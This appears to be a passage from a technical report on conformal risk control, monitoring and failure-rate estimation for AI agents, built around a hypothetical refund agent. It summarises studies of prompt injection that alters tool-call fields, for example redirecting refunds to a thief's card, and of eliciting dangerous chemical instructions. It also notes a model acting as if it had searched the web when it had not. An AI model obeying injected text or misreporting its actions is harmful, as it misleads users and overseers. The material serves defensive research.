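*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that can limit this share. It runs a separate hypothesis test for each threshold. Each test starts by assuming that the threshold is unsafe, meaning that its risk exceeds α. The retailer then calculates the probability of seeing so few errors if the true share were exactly α. If that probability, the p-value, is small enough, the method certifies the threshold as safe.

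Testing more thresholds makes it more likely that an unsafe one passes by chance. One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of tests, so with five thresholds and δ = 0.1, each p-value must be 0.02 or less. A less conservative remedy is fixed-sequence testing, in which the retailer tests the thresholds in an order it chose before seeing the calibration data, uses the full δ each time, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

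Suppose the retailer wants at most 2% of payments to be wrong and starts with the most cautious threshold in the table, 0.95, where the agent made 3 errors in 400 payments. If the true error rate were 2%, the chance of 3 or fewer errors would be about 4%, so this threshold passes, although it would have failed under the Bonferroni correction. At 0.90 the agent made 8 errors in 520 payments, which is only 1.5%, but the chance of 8 or fewer at a true error rate of 2% is about 29%, so the test fails and the search stops. With a threshold of 0.95, the agent would hand over about 6,000 requests a month.

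The search has to start at a threshold where the agent made at least 114 payments, because with these settings the retailer can't certify a threshold on fewer, even if none were errors. If the search started at a threshold so high that the agent paid only 80 requests, it would stop before certifying anything. In their test on image classification, Angelopoulos and colleagues excluded thresholds at which the model answered fewer than 25 cases.

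The method can also control several risks together by requiring a threshold to pass a test for each. The retailer might also require the agent to hand over no more than half of its requests, to keep the queue from stalling. In the example, the agent hands over 60% of requests at a threshold of 0.95, and 0.90 fails the error test, so no threshold would meet both conditions. The retailer would then know that it needs a better model or more staff.

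*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applies the same kind of test to language models that grade other models' answers. When the grading model is uncertain, the system evaluates the answer a second way before it abstains, which produces more verdicts than abstaining at once. In every configuration tested, the share of accepted verdicts that were wrong was at or below the target. A refund agent could similarly ask the customer for a receipt before handing the case to a person.

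### Losses that do not fall steadily

Conformal risk control cannot simply replace Learn then Test here, because the share of wrong payments can rise as the system becomes more cautious. If a threshold above 0.95 removed 300 correct payments and no wrong ones, the share would rise from 3 in 400 to 3 in 100. A loss that includes staff mistakes could also rise with caution, because staff are more likely to approve cases without reading them when more are handed over.

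The last step of the proof fails for such losses, because a more cautious threshold than the ideal one may have a higher loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues gave a counterexample in which the expected loss comes arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) shows how far the expected loss can exceed the target, depending on the number of thresholds. In a hypothetical example, every threshold but the last has a true error rate of 3%, errors are independent from one threshold to the next, and the agent pays nothing at the last threshold. With 999 cases and a 2% target, each unsafe threshold has about a 2% chance of looking safe by luck, and the rule takes the first one that does. With 10 unsafe thresholds, the expected error rate is about 0.6%, well within the target. With 100, the rule selects an unsafe threshold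 88% of the time, and the expected rate is 2.6%.

The 2022 paper restores the guarantee by replacing the loss at each threshold with the highest loss at that threshold or any more cautious one. This can make the system much too cautious if the loss rises and falls a lot across thresholds. Two papers from 2026 recover much of the guarantee without altering the loss.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, relies on stability, meaning how little the risk changes when one case is added to or removed from the calibration data. If the risk changes by at most β (beta), an organisation can keep the expected loss to at most α by aiming for α − β. He uses a running tally to apply this to errors among answered cases. With a 2% limit, each wrong payment adds 0.98, each right payment subtracts 0.02, and a hand-over adds nothing. A threshold meets the limit if the total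 is zero or less.

In a test on the ImageNet image collection with 1,000 calibration cases and a target accuracy of 90%, Angelopoulos estimated β at 0.006 by repeatedly resampling the calibration data. Accuracy was slightly below 90% without the correction and slightly above it with the correction. Learn then Test was considerably more conservative, as expected from its high-probability guarantee. Angelopoulos has not proved that the estimate of β is reliable, so the correction is less certain in practice than the theorem.

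Aldirawi and colleagues avoid this estimate. They assume independent cases, a finite list of thresholds and an average loss within the target α at the most cautious threshold. The expected loss then exceeds α by at most a bound calculated from the number of thresholds and cases. They also prove that, for this selection rule, the excess cannot in general shrink at a faster rate than this bound as cases accumulate. For 100 thresholds and a maximum loss of 1, the bound is 0.056 with 1,000 cases, 0.018 with 10,000 and 0.006 with 100,000. An organisation can subtract the bound from its target in advance, provided that the most cautious threshold also meets the lower target.

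In a test where a model had to find the objects in a photograph, with a target risk of 0.33, the uncorrected method exceeded the target in about 48% of random splits and the corrected method in about 1%. The correction raised the average number of objects reported per image from 5.1 to 8.7, while the 2022 repair raised it to 12.6.

A correction of 0.018 is small compared with a target of 0.33, but it would use up nearly all of the retailer's 2% target, even with 10,000 labelled requests. Learn then Test is more practical for errors as rare as wrong refunds, since its binomial test certified a threshold with 999 cases.

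### Conformal Arbitrage

A company that rents its model usually cannot retrain it or see its internal probabilities. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) applies conformal risk control without doing either. The method divides the work between a Primary model that is cheap or especially helpful and a Guardian model that is more accurate or more careful. The Guardian can also be a person.

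The Primary scores every possible action. The system keeps the highest-scoring action and any other within a margin λ of it. If only one action remains, the system takes it. Otherwise, the Guardian chooses from the remaining actions. A wider margin keeps more actions, so the Guardian has to choose more often. The loss is the Guardian's highest score for any possible action minus its highest score for any action the system kept. This loss cannot rise as the margin grows, so the standard rule can set λ.

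Overman and Bayati tested the method on 684 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The Primary was GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and the Guardian was the full GPT-4.1. They calibrated on 400 questions and averaged the results over 30 random splits.

| Policy | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 questions | Questions sent to the Guardian |
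|---|---|---|---|
| Primary alone | 55.9% | $0.03 | 0% |
| Conformal Arbitrage, α = 0.25 | 62.1% | $0.19 | 28% |
| Conformal Arbitrage, α = 0.10 | 76.6% | $0.41 | 62% |
| Conformal Arbitrage, α = 0.05 | 80.6% | $0.52 | 79% |
| Guardian alone | 83.3% | $0.62 | 100% |

With α = 0.10, the method guaranteed that accuracy would fall no more than ten percentage points below the Guardian's, and it fell about seven points below. The method was also about three points more accurate than assigning questions to the two models at random for the same cost. At the loosest setting, α = 0.25, it was about one point less accurate than random assignment. Calibration therefore guarantees a limit on lost accuracy, but not an improvement over simpler ways of dividing questions between the models.

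A second test used 3,552 prompts where the more helpful of two replies was less safe. Instead of a human reviewer, the Guardian was a fixed rule that picked the reply human annotators had marked as less severe. The average excess severity stayed within each of the six limits that Overman and Bayati tried.

The retailer could use its cheaper model as the Primary and its current model as the Guardian. Because the loss is relative to the Guardian, a 2% limit would cap the additional errors from using the cheaper model, but it would not cover the current model's own mistakes. If a member of staff were the Guardian, the limit would not cover refunds that the employee approved in error.

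The published tests also involve a single choice from a short list. A refund agent instead looks up an order, works out an amount, pays it and writes a reply. Free text such as the reply would need its own loss function. Overman and Bayati leave such agents to future work.

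## Keeping a guarantee when data change and agents take many steps

The guarantee of conformal risk control is harder to keep for a refund agent in daily use, because the agent's cases change over time and each request takes several actions. Several papers from 2026 extend the method to address these problems. One of them also shows that some targets cannot be met unless the system hands over a minimum share of its cases, whichever method sets the threshold.

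### The minimum share of hand-overs

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, derives this minimum for limits on the error rate among the cases a system acts on, such as the wrong share of payments. Let μ (mu) be the error rate if the system acted on every case, α the tolerated rate among the cases it acts on, and p the share of cases it acts on. Errors in the cases it acts on can then make up at most αp of all cases. Hand-overs can remove at most 1 − p, which happens if every case handed over would have been an error. Together these must account for all the errors, so

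μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which rearranges to 1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

Suppose the retailer's cheaper model would be wrong on 6% of requests if it paid them all, and the retailer tolerates errors in 2% of payments. The agent must then hand over at least 0.04/(1 − 0.02), or 4.1%, of requests. Out of 10,000 requests, 600 would be errors, and an agent that handed over 409 of those and nothing else would make 191 errors in 9,591 payments, just under 2%. If the worst outcome counts as only half an error, the minimum rises to 0.04/(0.5 − 0.02), or 8.3%, because each hand-over removes at most half an error.

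No real score picks out errors that well. In the earlier table, the lowest threshold with at most 2% of payments wrong was 0.90, where the agent handed over 48% of requests. Almost all of the difference between 4.1% and 48% arises because the score ranks some correct payments below wrong ones. With a random score, the agent could meet the target only by handing over every request.

The retailer therefore can't use the formula to work out how many staff it needs, but it can use it to rule out a plan. If staff can take only 300 requests a month, no calibration method will bring this model's payments within 2%. The retailer also has to estimate μ, and the simple error margin that Kotte uses is 3.9 percentage points with 1,000 labelled cases. Subtracting that margin from the estimate lowers the provable minimum from 4.1% to 0.1%, so the check is most useful when a model is far from its target.

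Kotte's study covered 716 configurations, each combining one of six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), one of eight datasets, a confidence score and a target error rate from 5% to 20%. The tasks were finding names in text, filling in structured records, answering questions and choosing among multiple-choice answers. Kotte calibrated on 60% of each dataset and tested on the rest. The most successful of three statistical bounds certified a threshold in 80 configurations, and all 80 met their targets on the test data. But 72 of them came from the 88 configurations where the loss varied least. On one set of search-engine questions, the average error rate was 80%, so a 10% target would require handing over at least 78% of the questions. The models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones make fewer errors, which lowers this minimum but doesn't change the formula for it.

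### Thresholds that adapt to errors

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, responds to changing data by adjusting the threshold as results come in. The system becomes more cautious after each error and slightly less cautious after each case without one. With a 2% target and a step size of 0.01, a wrong payment would raise the refund agent's threshold by 0.0098 and any other request would lower it by 0.0002, so one error in 50 requests, the target rate, would leave the threshold where it started.

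In the long run, wrong payments therefore stay near 2% of all requests, however the requests change. The average can exceed the target by at most 1 divided by the product of the step size and the number of requests. For a month of 10,000 requests, that is one percentage point, so the retailer could make 300 wrong payments instead of 200, and the extra 100 could all fall in one afternoon. The retailer also has to learn of each error quickly, but customers seldom report receiving money they are not owed.

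Kotte tested fixed and adaptive thresholds under several kinds of distribution shift. When the shift was gradual, as when later news articles followed earlier ones, fixed thresholds missed the target in 15 of 25 configurations and adaptive ones in 1. Abrupt shifts were much harder to handle. Kotte tested 16 transfers in which the system was calibrated on one dataset and run on another, such as from news articles to social media posts, with a target error rate of 10%. Fixed thresholds missed the target on 14 transfers, as did adaptive thresholds at each of seven step sizes. On the transfers that met the target, the system handed over nearly every case. Error rates on the new data ranged from 40% to 84%, so any valid method would have had to hand over at least 33% to 82% of cases, depending on the transfer.

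The adaptive half of this result is weaker evidence than it looks. Under the rule as Kotte prints it, an error lowers the score a case needs before the system acts on it, so the system acts more often after a mistake. The reported hand-over rates fit that reading. On eight of the 16 transfers, the adaptive system handed over 10% of cases or fewer, although its error rate would have been at least 45% if it had acted on them all. A rule that moved the other way would have handed over most of those cases.

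In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) ran adaptive conformal inference on test questions arranged in deliberately unfavourable orders. In 15 of 16 settings, the share of errors among released answers rose above the limit at some point in at least one run. This did not violate the method's guarantee, which covers only the long-run average. But a company whose contract caps errors at every moment could not rely on that guarantee.

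### Monitoring as a bet

A monitor that received a label for every case never exceeded the target on Kotte's 16 transfers, because it certified none of them and so never acted. On other data, where the target was achievable, it acted on 65% to 97% of cases and stayed within the target.

Such a monitor works like a bet against the claim that a threshold is unsafe. For a threshold of 0.90, for example, the claim is that 2% or more of the payments above it are wrong. The retailer starts with an imaginary balance of $1. After each labelled request that scores above 0.90, it multiplies the balance by 1 + bα if paying was right and by 1 − b(1 − α) if paying was wrong, where b is the size of the stake and α is the 2% limit. With b = 0.5, the factors are 1.01 and 0.51.

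If exactly 2% of payments are wrong, the bet is fair, because 0.98 × 1.01 + 0.02 × 0.51 = 1. If more are wrong, the balance shrinks on average. By Ville's inequality, an account that starts at $1 in a fair or losing game has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching $10. So the retailer can treat the threshold as safe once the balance reaches $10, accepting at most a 10% chance of doing so wrongly.

The monitor is suitable for daily use because the bet's guarantee covers every check, however many the retailer makes. Statisticians call such a monitor anytime-valid. If the retailer instead ran the binomial test from the previous section after every payment, an unsafe threshold would have many chances to pass by luck.

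The account reaches $10 after 232 correct payments in a row, and each error adds about 68 to the number of correct payments needed. If 1% of payments are wrong, certification takes roughly 740 payments. A retailer that staked the maximum would need 114 correct payments in a row, the same number as in the one-off test, but a single error would empty the account for good. If the retailer tests five thresholds together and divides the 10% equally among them, the goal for each rises from $10 to $50.

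#### Labels for the cases the system declined

Suppose the agent now pays only requests that score above 0.90, and the retailer wants to know whether 0.80 would also be safe. The answer depends on requests that score between 0.80 and 0.90, which all go to staff. Unless someone records what the agent would have done with them and whether that was right, the account for 0.80 lacks the necessary evidence. Khosravi and Huo note that a monitor with labels only for the cases it acted on remains valid but can never move to a less cautious threshold, so one that starts by handing over every case will keep doing so.

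Labels for the handed-over requests take the retailer less extra work, because staff decide those requests anyway. Nobody reviews the payments made without staff. Khosravi and Huo show that checking a random fraction of cases preserves the guarantee but can slow certification in proportion. If the retailer checked one request in ten, the 232 correct payments needed for certification could become 2,320.

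Kotte also proves that labels for acted-on cases alone are not enough when the data can change in any way. In the proof, an adversary waits for the first case the system acts on and makes it an error. The same adversary would defeat a monitor that saw every label, so the proof is less convincing than the practical argument about missing evidence. The adversary is still realistic, because a fraudster who changes tactics the day after a threshold passes will collect some refunds before any monitor can react.

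#### Results for Conformal Selective Acting

Khosravi and Huo designed their method for specialised models that one organisation runs on its own data, such as a hospital whose contract caps errors at 5% of released answers. An automatic checker labels every answer. The method keeps one betting account per threshold and always uses the least cautious threshold that has passed. In 480 test runs on medical, legal, financial, scientific and mathematical questions, the error rate never exceeded the limit. The researchers chose limits between 5% and 25% for their main comparison, and at those limits the method released 29% to 72% of answers.

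In the 16 settings with unfavourable orders, the method again had no violations, but it released nothing in nine of them. Khosravi and Huo say in their abstract that it avoids refusal in every setting, which their results contradict. It still did better than conformal risk control, which also released nothing in nine settings and broke the limit in four others. The new method therefore released something while staying within the limit in seven settings, compared with three for conformal risk control.

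Those tests reordered a fixed set of questions without adding new kinds of question. The proof also assumes that a threshold stays safe once it becomes safe, and the basic version never withdraws a certificate. A second version closes all the accounts on a schedule and starts again. Each restart takes about 100 to 400 cases. The retailer has about 330 requests a day and a stricter limit than most of those in the tests, so it would need at least a day of hand-overs after every restart, and probably several.

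### A warning that needs no labels

Labels for unaided payments may take weeks to arrive, so an immediate sign that the data have shifted would be useful. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) reports one in a system that first sorts network traffic into five categories, such as normal use or a denial-of-service attack, and then identifies the variant of the attack. At each step, conformal prediction keeps every label whose probability exceeds a calibrated threshold.

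Li calibrated the first step on one network's traffic and ran it on another's, using six models and both directions of transfer. In all 12 combinations, the prediction set contained the right category for none of the 2,000 samples. Wrong predictions don't fully explain this, since two of the models still ranked the right category first in more than 77% of cases in one direction. The models had given very high probabilities on familiar traffic, so calibration set a very high threshold for including a category. For one model the threshold was 98.8%, but on the new traffic that model never gave the right category a probability above 86.6%.

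As a result, between 96% and 100% of the prediction sets were empty. On familiar traffic, calibration holds that share to about 5%. An operator could see the jump immediately without knowing the right answers. If an empty set leads to a hand-over, the failure is also fairly safe, though expensive. For the refund agent, the hand-over rate would similarly jump from 24% to nearly 100% overnight.

The warning sign, a rise in hand-overs, appears only when unfamiliar cases make the model less confident. A thief who has learned what an approved request looks like gets high scores and causes no extra hand-overs, so the retailer still needs to audit some payments.

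### How errors add up across steps

If each step of a task fails 1% of the time and failures are independent, a 20-step task fails with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Li gives two limits that don't require independence. The chance that at least one step fails is never more than the sum of the separate chances, here 20%. The lower limit of about 18% also holds if each step fails at most 1% of the time among tasks where all earlier steps succeeded.

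An organisation can therefore keep the risk of a 20-step task within 2% by limiting the risk of each step to 0.1%. To support that limit, conformal risk control requires at least 999 labelled, error-free cases for each step.

The sum overstates the risk when the same difficult cases cause errors at several steps. If two steps each fail 5% of the time, at least one fails in 9.75% of tasks when the failures are independent, but in only 8.3% when their correlation is 0.3. Li measured correlations near zero on one network's data and 0.58 on average on the other's, so an organisation cannot assume that its errors will overlap this way. An organisation can also accidentally produce a misleading correlation, as in an earlier version of Li's experiment, where the average was 0.78 because the labels in the second step merely renamed those in the first. With three or more steps, knowing how often each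 pair fails together is not enough to calculate how often at least one step fails.

A company that controls the whole agent can avoid adding up errors across steps by labelling whole requests. The retailer would count a request as an error if anything in it went wrong, give each request one score before any money moves, and calibrate one threshold. The guarantee then doesn't depend on the number of steps. Li's approach is for systems whose parts come from different suppliers and can't be calibrated together. It was tested on only two steps. The whole sequence met its 90% target on average, though one of the 12 combinations reached 89.4%.

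### Separate limits for the fields of a tool call

As with the product groups earlier, a single limit for the whole action can hide errors in its most dangerous part. When the refund agent calls its payment tool, it fills in fields such as the card, the amount and a note. Text from a customer's message may influence the note but should never determine the card. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that hide instructions in the text an agent reads, and measures how often those instructions change a field against the user's wishes.

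In their data, fields that direct an action, such as a recipient or an account, made up about 12% of all fields. If a single 1% limit covers all fields and every error falls in this group, the group's error rate can reach 1%/0.12, or about 8%. Suppose a retailer's refund requests each have eight fields, including one for the card. A month's 10,000 requests contain 80,000 fields, so a 1% limit allows 800 errors, and all 800 could be payments to a thief's card. To keep the card field's error rate to 1% using only the joint limit, the retailer would have to set that limit at 0.125%.

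Rahman and colleagues instead give each role its own threshold and limit. A 1% limit then needs at least 99 labelled examples of the role. They had 145 to 531 examples of destination fields per model, which was enough. Passwords and other credentials appeared at most 22 times in a calibration set, too few for a limit below 1/23, or 4.3%. The researchers therefore pooled credentials with destinations and commands. The pool can meet a 1% limit, but credentials alone have no such guarantee, since all the errors in the pool might involve credentials.

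They tested the method on recorded runs of six models from 2024 and 2025. The table compares the method with a single limit for the whole call and with a fixed threshold modelled on PACT, an earlier defence that traces where each field's value came from.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed if flagged calls are rejected | Tasks completed if flagged values are replaced | Harmless fields changed or blocked |
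|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| One limit for the whole call | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| Fixed threshold modelled on PACT | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| Separate limit for each role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

Separate limits stopped every attack, but task completion fell from 35.1% to 9.9% when the system rejected flagged calls. Replacing a suspicious value with one from a trusted source reversed much of that drop. The retailer could do this for the card field by always paying the card on the original order, and would then hardly need a statistical limit for that field. Because the researchers replayed recorded runs, they could not see whether an agent would have found another way to finish its task after a call was rejected.

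Most of the robustness came from separating the roles rather than from the conformal calibration. When the attacks or models changed and the thresholds stayed the same, ordinary fixed thresholds for each role also met the limit in all eight test conditions. Calibration made a difference when the researchers recomputed the thresholds on labelled data from the new conditions. The conformal version then met the limit in 97.5% of cases, compared with 89.4% for the ordinary version.

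The limit also gives less protection against attacks when they are rare, because it counts errors as a share of all fields in a role, including those that nobody attacked. In the benchmarks, attackers targeted at least 85% of these fields. If they targeted only 1% of the retailer's card fields, every attack could succeed without breaking a 1% limit. Rahman and colleagues offer a version that calibrates on attacked fields alone, but to use it the retailer would probably have to stage attacks on its own agent. Neither version covers an agent that chooses the wrong tool or leaves out a necessary action.

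### Agents that operate phones

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that use a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. Before each action, a model trained for the purpose estimates the risk of harm, given the user's goal and the current screen. Calibration sets the highest estimated risk at which the agent may act alone. A second model examines blocked actions and recommends asking the user, reconsidering or stopping. The system also fixes the user's goal at the start and treats text on the screen as evidence, never as instructions.

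The researchers wrote 150 tasks that could lead to harm, such as unwanted payments or disclosures, and 150 harmless ones. On the risky tasks, CORA scored 79.8% on a measure of whether the system intervened correctly over the whole task, while AutoGLM, a phone agent without the added controls, scored 44.4%. But CORA's harm rate was also higher, at 4.37% compared with AutoGLM's 3.58%. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a harm rate of 0.40%, which Feng and colleagues attribute to extreme caution or to stopping tasks early.

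CORA's rate of needless intervention was 19.2% on the potentially harmful tasks and 0.4% on the harmless ones, so ordinary use would involve few interruptions. In a separate test of 20 everyday tasks, CORA completed eight and AutoGLM six, a difference too small to show that the controls improve performance.

Feng and colleagues say a 1% limit means that at most 1% of the agent's autonomous actions are harmful. However, their formula divides harmful actions by all proposed actions, including blocked ones, so the rate among the actions the agent takes can be higher. The limit also applies to actions, not tasks. One set of their tests used a target of 5%, which would allow an average of one harmful action per task if each task took 20 actions. To limit harm per task, they would have to calibrate on whole tasks and count a task as a loss if any action in it did harm. At 20 actions each, the 1,075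 cases in those tests would make about 54 tasks, too few to support any limit below 1.8%.

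## Estimating failure rates from tests and operating records

Calibrated thresholds suit failures that happen often enough to label and that a score can help predict. Leaks of customer data are too rare for that. To estimate how often the refund agent leaks data, the retailer has to use tests or the agent's operating record, and either will most likely contain no leaks.

### The limit that a clean record supports

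If the agent has the same probability p of a leak on every request, and the requests are independent, the chance of n requests in a row without a leak is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, because any higher value would produce n leak-free requests less than 5% of the time. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the limit is about 3/n.

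The earlier sample of 50 requests without a wrong refund gives an upper limit of 5.8% on the failure rate, which would allow up to 580 wrong refunds a month. To show that leaks occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests, the retailer needs 29,956 requests without a leak, which would take three months to collect. Someone has to check every reply, because an unnoticed leak would be counted as a success. The retailer's guess of one leak in five years amounts to 1 in 600,000 requests, and proving that rate would take 15 years.

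If the agent leaks once, the test needs about 47,400 requests instead of 29,956, which takes nearly five months. The retailer also can't plan for the shorter test and extend it only if a leak occurs, because that would give the agent two chances to pass. An agent that leaks on exactly 1 in 10,000 requests would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. The retailer has to fix the number of requests in advance or use an anytime-valid monitor.

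Some losses, such as the share of a refund that goes to the wrong person, can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Zhang and Kang's *Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios* gives more general bounds for these. The simplest, Hoeffding's inequality, adds √(ln(2/δ)/2n) to the average observed loss, where δ is the accepted chance of error. It is a poor choice for rare failures because, even after 29,956 clean requests, its 95% limit is 0.78%, which is 78 times as high as a limit of 1 in 10,000.

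### Driverless cars and the human baseline

A failure rate needs a unit of exposure, such as a request or a mile, so that a growing service does not look more dangerous just because it does more work. Driverless cars have an unusually long public record of failures measured this way. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research institute, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. US roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

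Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost RAND's distance, but RAND's figure is sufficient only if nobody dies over those miles. Waymo still publishes no separate comparison of deaths because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. Injuries are much more common, so comparing them takes fewer miles. The table gives injury crashes per million miles.

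| Area | Waymo | Human baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's own rate varies fairly little from city to city, while the human baseline is more than three times as high in some cities as in others. The percentages therefore depend heavily on how Waymo builds the baseline.

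Waymo starts with police crash records and total mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, keeping only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since dense areas tend to have more crashes. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles and a fleet's record has one entry for each of its own vehicles involved. It also adjusts for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without that adjustment, the baseline would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%, so the adjustment increases the reduction but doesn't account for all of it.

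The human baseline includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. To compare itself with sober, attentive drivers, Waymo would need to know how many miles they drive, and nobody has that figure. Waymo also lacks the data to adjust for the time of day.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, made its own comparison using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers discarded duplicate reports and judged which of the remaining crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 68% fewer of these police-reportable crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own estimate. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample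 was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

IIHS is more critical of the federal reporting system. Companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for its competitors. The retailer could have the same problem if it logged every wrong refund but not how many requests each version of the agent handled.

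Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also see the data as limited because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways too, because the company has driven too few miles on them for a firm result.

Crash rates omit driving errors that don't cause a crash. If a driverless car entered a closed construction zone on a freeway without hitting anything, a rate that included freeways would count the miles but no crash. The 82% figure excludes freeways, so it would not count even the miles. An average also hides differences between kinds of crash. Waymo's injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections were 96% below the baseline, but front-to-rear crashes were only 48% below it.

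### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

Developers of language models want to estimate the rates of failures too rare to appear in their tests. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two methods for doing this on small models. The first, importance sampling, searches for inputs that cause the rare output and then corrects the estimate for having looked for them. The second fits a probability distribution to the scores a model gives its possible outputs and extrapolates. Importance sampling worked better, and both methods beat plain random testing.

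Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from each query's probability of causing a failure, p, which they call its elicitation probability. A model that refuses a dangerous request almost every time may still have a small chance of answering it. They convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the ten highest scores in the test set against the logarithm of how many queries it takes to find one that risky. If the points lie on a straight line, extending it gives a forecast for a much larger set of queries.

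In this invented example, the retailer measured, for each of 1,000 test requests, the probability that the agent's reply contains another customer's address. The first two rows come from the test and the last two from the line.

| Requests needed to find one this risky | −ln p | Probability of a leak, p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 0.00001% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13.5% |

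Each tenfold increase in requests halves −ln p, so the values form a straight line on the transformed scale. The test would probably contain no leaks, but the riskiest request in ten months of work would have about a one-in-seven chance of causing a leak. The retailer could not measure a probability of 0.00001% by running a request repeatedly. It would need the probabilities that the model assigns to each word, which the provider of a rented model may not reveal.

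Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, and compared the forecasts with the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. To save computation, the main tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, although a model could word the same instructions in many other ways.

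The new method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, so some of the others must have been far off. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates matter because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

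In a later, less favourable test, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

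They give two explanations. The line may curve upwards beyond the test data, or the larger set may contain a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts. A test set of 44 prompts would contain none of them about 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 would usually contain at least one. A line fitted to the ordinary prompts could not have predicted how the model would respond to those attacks. For the refund agent, hidden instructions in a complaint could be the missing kind of input.

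Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its risk scores follow the line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely. A company that rents its model usually can't train it this way.

#### Forecasts checked after release

When failures are more frequent, researchers can estimate their rate more directly. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took anonymised ChatGPT conversations with an older OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader counted the failures in these replies to forecast the failure rate after release. Once the model was released, the researchers checked the forecast by running the same grader on real traffic.

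Across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the replay forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For GPT-5.4, however, the researchers found no evidence that the forecasts were more accurate overall than assuming each rate would stay at the previous model's level. The forecasts were more useful when behaviour changed, predicting the right direction for 84% of the rates that rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

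The largest forecast error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this 21-fold error to differences between the replay software and the live service. Replays can also miss very rare failures. A replay of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

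The retailer could replay its old refund requests whenever the developer releases a new model, as long as the payment tool is a simulation. Williams and colleagues tested simulated tools on coding tasks by asking a model to pick the real transcript from a pair. The model picked the simulated transcript 11.6% of the time when the simulator was basic. The rate rose to 49.5%, about chance, when the researchers gave the simulator the original conversation, the code and examples of past tool responses.

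### CENTRY's running estimate of hidden risk

A replay estimates risk on one date, but the risk can change later. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a system that updates its estimate after every interaction. It treats risk as a quantity that affects behaviour but cannot be observed directly. It tracks one such quantity for each of three sources (data, hardware and the model) and a fourth for normal variation within a conversation, so that a brief oddity is not mistaken for a lasting rise in risk.

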